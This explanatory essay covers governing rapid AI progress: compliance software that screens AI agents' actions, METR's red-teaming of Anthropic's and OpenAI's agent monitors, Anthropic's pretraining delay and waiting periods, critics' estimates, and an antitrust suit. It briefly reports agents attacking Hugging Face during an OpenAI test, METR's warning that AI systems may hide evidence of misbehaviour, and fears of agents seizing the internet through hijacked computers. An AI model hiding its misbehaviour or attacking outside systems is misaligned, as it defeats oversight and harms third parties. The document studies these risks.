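The Accord may still have some effect. Anthropic cited it when giving METR access two weeks later, although Anthropic had already promised that access. A better test will be whether the companies that had made no such promise give evaluators similar access, and what those evaluators may publish.

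### Letting software check compliance

Even embedded evaluators cannot watch every action of thousands of AI agents. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes software that would stand between a company's AI systems and its data. It would intercept each action, estimate its risk, and allow, change or block it, or pass it to a person. It would make routine decisions in under a tenth of a second and keep a record that is hard to alter. For comparison, the paper cites a cyberattack in which the intruder moved to a second system within 27 seconds, far too fast for human approval. The software would also look for rules that cause too many false alarms or that people routinely bypass, and suggest revisions.

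Nobody has yet tested the proposed design in use, and false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them break a rule. Software that catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless actions would flag about 1,010 actions a day, of which only about ten would be real violations. At three minutes each, checking them would take about 50 hours of work a day.

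The software also works only as well as its version of the rule. It can enforce a ban on sending customer data outside the company, but a rule like "take reasonable care" has to be interpreted first. Whoever writes the code decides what it means, and the public may never see that decision. If the software rewrites its own rules based on past results, it could gradually learn to permit whatever its users do most often.

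Someone independent therefore has to test the checker. An evaluator could secretly plant 300 violations in ordinary work. If the software catches all of them, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of similar violations. This test gives little evidence about whether the software would catch a kind of violation that nobody thought to plant. METR's staff have tried a more creative approach. They spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic, then did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, and found new weaknesses at both companies. METR also warns that AI systems may begin to hide evidence of their own misbehaviour, so records of their behaviour need as much protection as the systems themselves.

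### What faster revision costs

If a regulator can change a rule every month, companies have less reason to prepare for the current version. Suppose a firm needs six months to build a monitoring system that satisfies a new code. If the code changes every three months, the system could be two versions behind by the time it is ready. Large AI companies can afford a permanent team to keep up with the changes, but a small competitor may not be able to.

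Frequent revision also gives the public less time to object. American agencies normally invite comments on a proposed rule, often for 30 to 60 days. If a charity needs three weeks of one person's time to study each proposal, monthly revisions to a single rule would take up 36 weeks a year. The companies affected by the rule would have staff working on the subject anyway, so faster revision can give industry more influence even if everyone has an equal right to comment. Private regulators and embedded evaluators increase this risk because they depend on the companies for information and, in some designs, for money.

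A legislature could reduce these problems by making some parts of a rule harder to change than others. It could set the goal, the penalties and the evaluators' right of access in a statute, and let an agency revise the tests. In an emergency, the agency could tighten a test within days, but the change would expire after six months unless the agency completed a public consultation. Companies could then plan for a stable goal, and the public would have a say before a temporary measure became permanent. The agency could still abuse this power by reissuing the same emergency rule every six months, so the statute would also need to limit renewals.

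## Slowing AI development to give institutions time

Slower AI progress would reduce the need for frequent rule changes and would also help organisations that will never manage a quarterly review. "Pacing the frontier" means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work and institutions have time to keep up.

### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. On that timetable, the United States drops the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led them to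 choose a much riskier course.

If people's thoughts and conversations had also sped up tenfold, the same history would have happened faster. The danger comes from speeding up technology alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also keep to fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, it would go through 30 years' worth of change in the three years the EU took to pass its AI Act.

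MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring about such a decade. They estimate that the total thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two totals are similar, research overall would speed up sharply, though less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. They mainly recommend preparing for fast progress, and do not argue that it is worse than slow progress. Their argument supports slowing AI only if institutions cannot prepare in time.

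Even the twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is much smaller than a tenfold speed-up across all of technology, which has not happened so far.

### Slow adoption as a brake

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that developers first have to turn new AI methods into products, which people and organisations then have to adopt, and that each stage has its own limits on speed. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to intervene and needs to worry less about how fast capabilities grow.

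Both pairs of authors believe that institutions change slowly, but they disagree about whether this is dangerous. The danger depends on the kind of lag. Unlike a lag in oversight, a lag in use gives some protection, because an AI system that few organisations have adopted can do only limited damage through them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think even this AI would run into external obstacles, which better technical design cannot remove. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects both the speed limits and the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

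The small effects firms have reported so far support what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into their account. It happened during a test, so the harm did not depend on anyone outside OpenAI adopting the model. It came from development rather than deployment, unless "deployment" includes a company testing its own AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was small and that OpenAI needed a better sandbox and quicker staff, not slower models. Their case on safety also doesn't rest on slow adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that they would counter misuse through resilience, meaning many separate defences across society. They consider this sturdier than trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, which relies on a single chokepoint. But defences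 also take time to build. If AI finds security flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, society becomes less resilient even if everyone agrees on the remedy.

Narayanan (2026) defends the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but says it might not hold if there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September, he wrote that people stay in control partly because AI research still needs them, and that this could change if AI ran the whole process. He considered such a closed loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. One of Amodei's proposals has the same target.

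### What Amodei proposed

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

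He changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, and just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's September plan began with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could accept on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states such as China. By the end of November, Amodei had turned the plan into an outline for legislation, and Anthropic had taken several more steps on its own.

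Anthropic postponed the pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

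As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it. The aim is to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

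Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the training delay changed Anthropic's plans. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the original schedule with the new one.

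### Six weeks, or two to three days?

If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). With the same doubling time, the time horizon grows by less than 2 per cent in three days.

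The larger figure would be right if all progress stopped for six weeks. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay covers pretraining, not Anthropic's other research and development. Researchers can keep improving their methods, so a model that starts training in January should be better than one that started in November. Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

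A simple formula, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. If a new model makes research faster by a fraction g, using it d days later postpones the progress that follows by

d × g / (1 + g)

A 42-day delay sets research back by 2.4 days if the model speeds up research by 6 per cent, and by 21 days if the model doubles its speed.

The formula assumes that the danger comes with a later model. If the postponed model were the first dangerous one, the danger would arrive nearly six weeks later. Lifland also thinks the group's estimate is slightly too low.

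Neither figure measures how much safer the next model will be. The delay gives Anthropic six more weeks to secure its computers before they hold a new set of weights that someone could steal, even if its rivals and its own researchers carry on as usual. It could therefore help Anthropic prepare for one model while barely slowing the field.

A waiting period does more to slow AI because it applies to every new model. Lifland gives these median estimates, all with wide uncertainty:

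| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume the policy stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates for the longer wait also assume the policy starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. Under the simple formula, a 14-day wait delays research by 4.7 days if the new model speeds up research by 50%. Six such models in a row would delay it by four weeks in total.

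A single delay also does little for an organisation that revises its procedures every two years, because the organisation still faces 64-fold growth over each cycle once training resumes. Repeated waits lengthen the doubling time. If each four-month doubling came from one new model that sped up research by 50%, a 14-day wait with each model would reduce the two-year growth to about 55-fold, and a 75-day wait would reduce it to about 32-fold.

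### Critics who want a longer pause

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations and that no progress happens during the waits. Even with these assumptions, which are generous to the company, the waits would delay the loss of control by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do.

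Lifland likes waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards.

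Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks very small, so an extra year or two would be valuable. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, a delay of a few months would mostly postpone the danger.

### China and the cost of waiting

Amodei still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a slowdown of several years would last much longer than their lead. Lifland accepts that the lead is short and concludes that the United States needs a deal with China. Amodei wants both international coordination and export controls. He and Mowshowitz agree that the American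 lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions.

If the AI Futures Project is right about the training delay, the delay does little to shorten that lead or postpone danger. Anthropic could still lose sales, because its next product may arrive later. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although other news may have contributed.

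A slowdown could also postpone medical treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a few months' delay could lead to many deaths.

The loss from a delay is smaller if something other than the AI model is holding up the benefits. Anthropic's customers keep their current models during the delay, and most firms have barely begun to reorganise around those. A new drug would still need regulatory approval. The longer the use lag, the less society gives up by slowing frontier development. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption therefore weakens this objection to pacing, even though they oppose drastic intervention. They think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do more harm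 than good by worsening familiar problems such as inequality.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, but if the companies all agree to slow down together, they may break the law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, hoping to represent other subscribers across the United States.

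Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI all responded favourably to Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several companies, that described the pressure not to slow down alone. These are only allegations, and public support for an idea is not necessarily an agreement to act on it.

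*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait should fall outside their complaint if Anthropic decided on them alone. A joint promise by all four companies to wait 90 days would be much riskier legally.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to companies seeking an exemption or lobbying for regulation, but that President Trump had rejected calls to regulate AI.

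This is a legal lag in which a rule exists but its application is unclear. Antitrust law stops rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a court may now have to decide how it applies when the rivals say they are preventing a catastrophe. Congress could avoid the question by making the waiting period compulsory. Each company would then be obeying a law instead of an agreement with its competitors, and none would lose customers by waiting alone.

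### What institutions could do with the time

Any time gained has to be long enough for the work that institutions need to finish. Recent examples give an idea of the scale:

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI reorganises its safety procedures after the July attack | About 4 months |
| The EU passes an amendment postponing some AI duties | About 8 months |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect after becoming law | 18 months |
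| European bodies publish their first AI standard after a request | 41 months |

Even Lifland's largest estimated gain, five months, would be long enough only for the company. The year or two that Amodei suggests could be long enough for the amendment or for starting a new regulator, but not for another standard at the European pace. A short pause is therefore most useful to an AI company that already knows what it has to fix. Governments would need a longer pause, or would have to finish much of the work before it began.

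Future AI may help with many technical problems, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some solutions, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before the most rapid change, so these should come first. Governments should also start hiring early, because an AI can draft a safety standard in minutes but cannot shorten the wait for an inspector's security clearance.

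Extra time doesn't help if an institution only postpones its deadline. If the EU still lacks technical standards when the postponed duties begin in December 2027, companies will be little better prepared than they would have been in August 2026.

A pause that ends when the work is finished would avoid this problem, but someone has to judge whether it is finished. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress in January. Outsiders could check that decision more easily if the company published the tests it has to pass and let its embedded evaluators report the results.

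Evaluators could also use the waiting period after each new model. METR's staff needed three weeks to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems, so they could not repeat that work within 14 days. A 60-day wait would leave more than five weeks to fix any weaknesses they found before the model began helping to build its successor.
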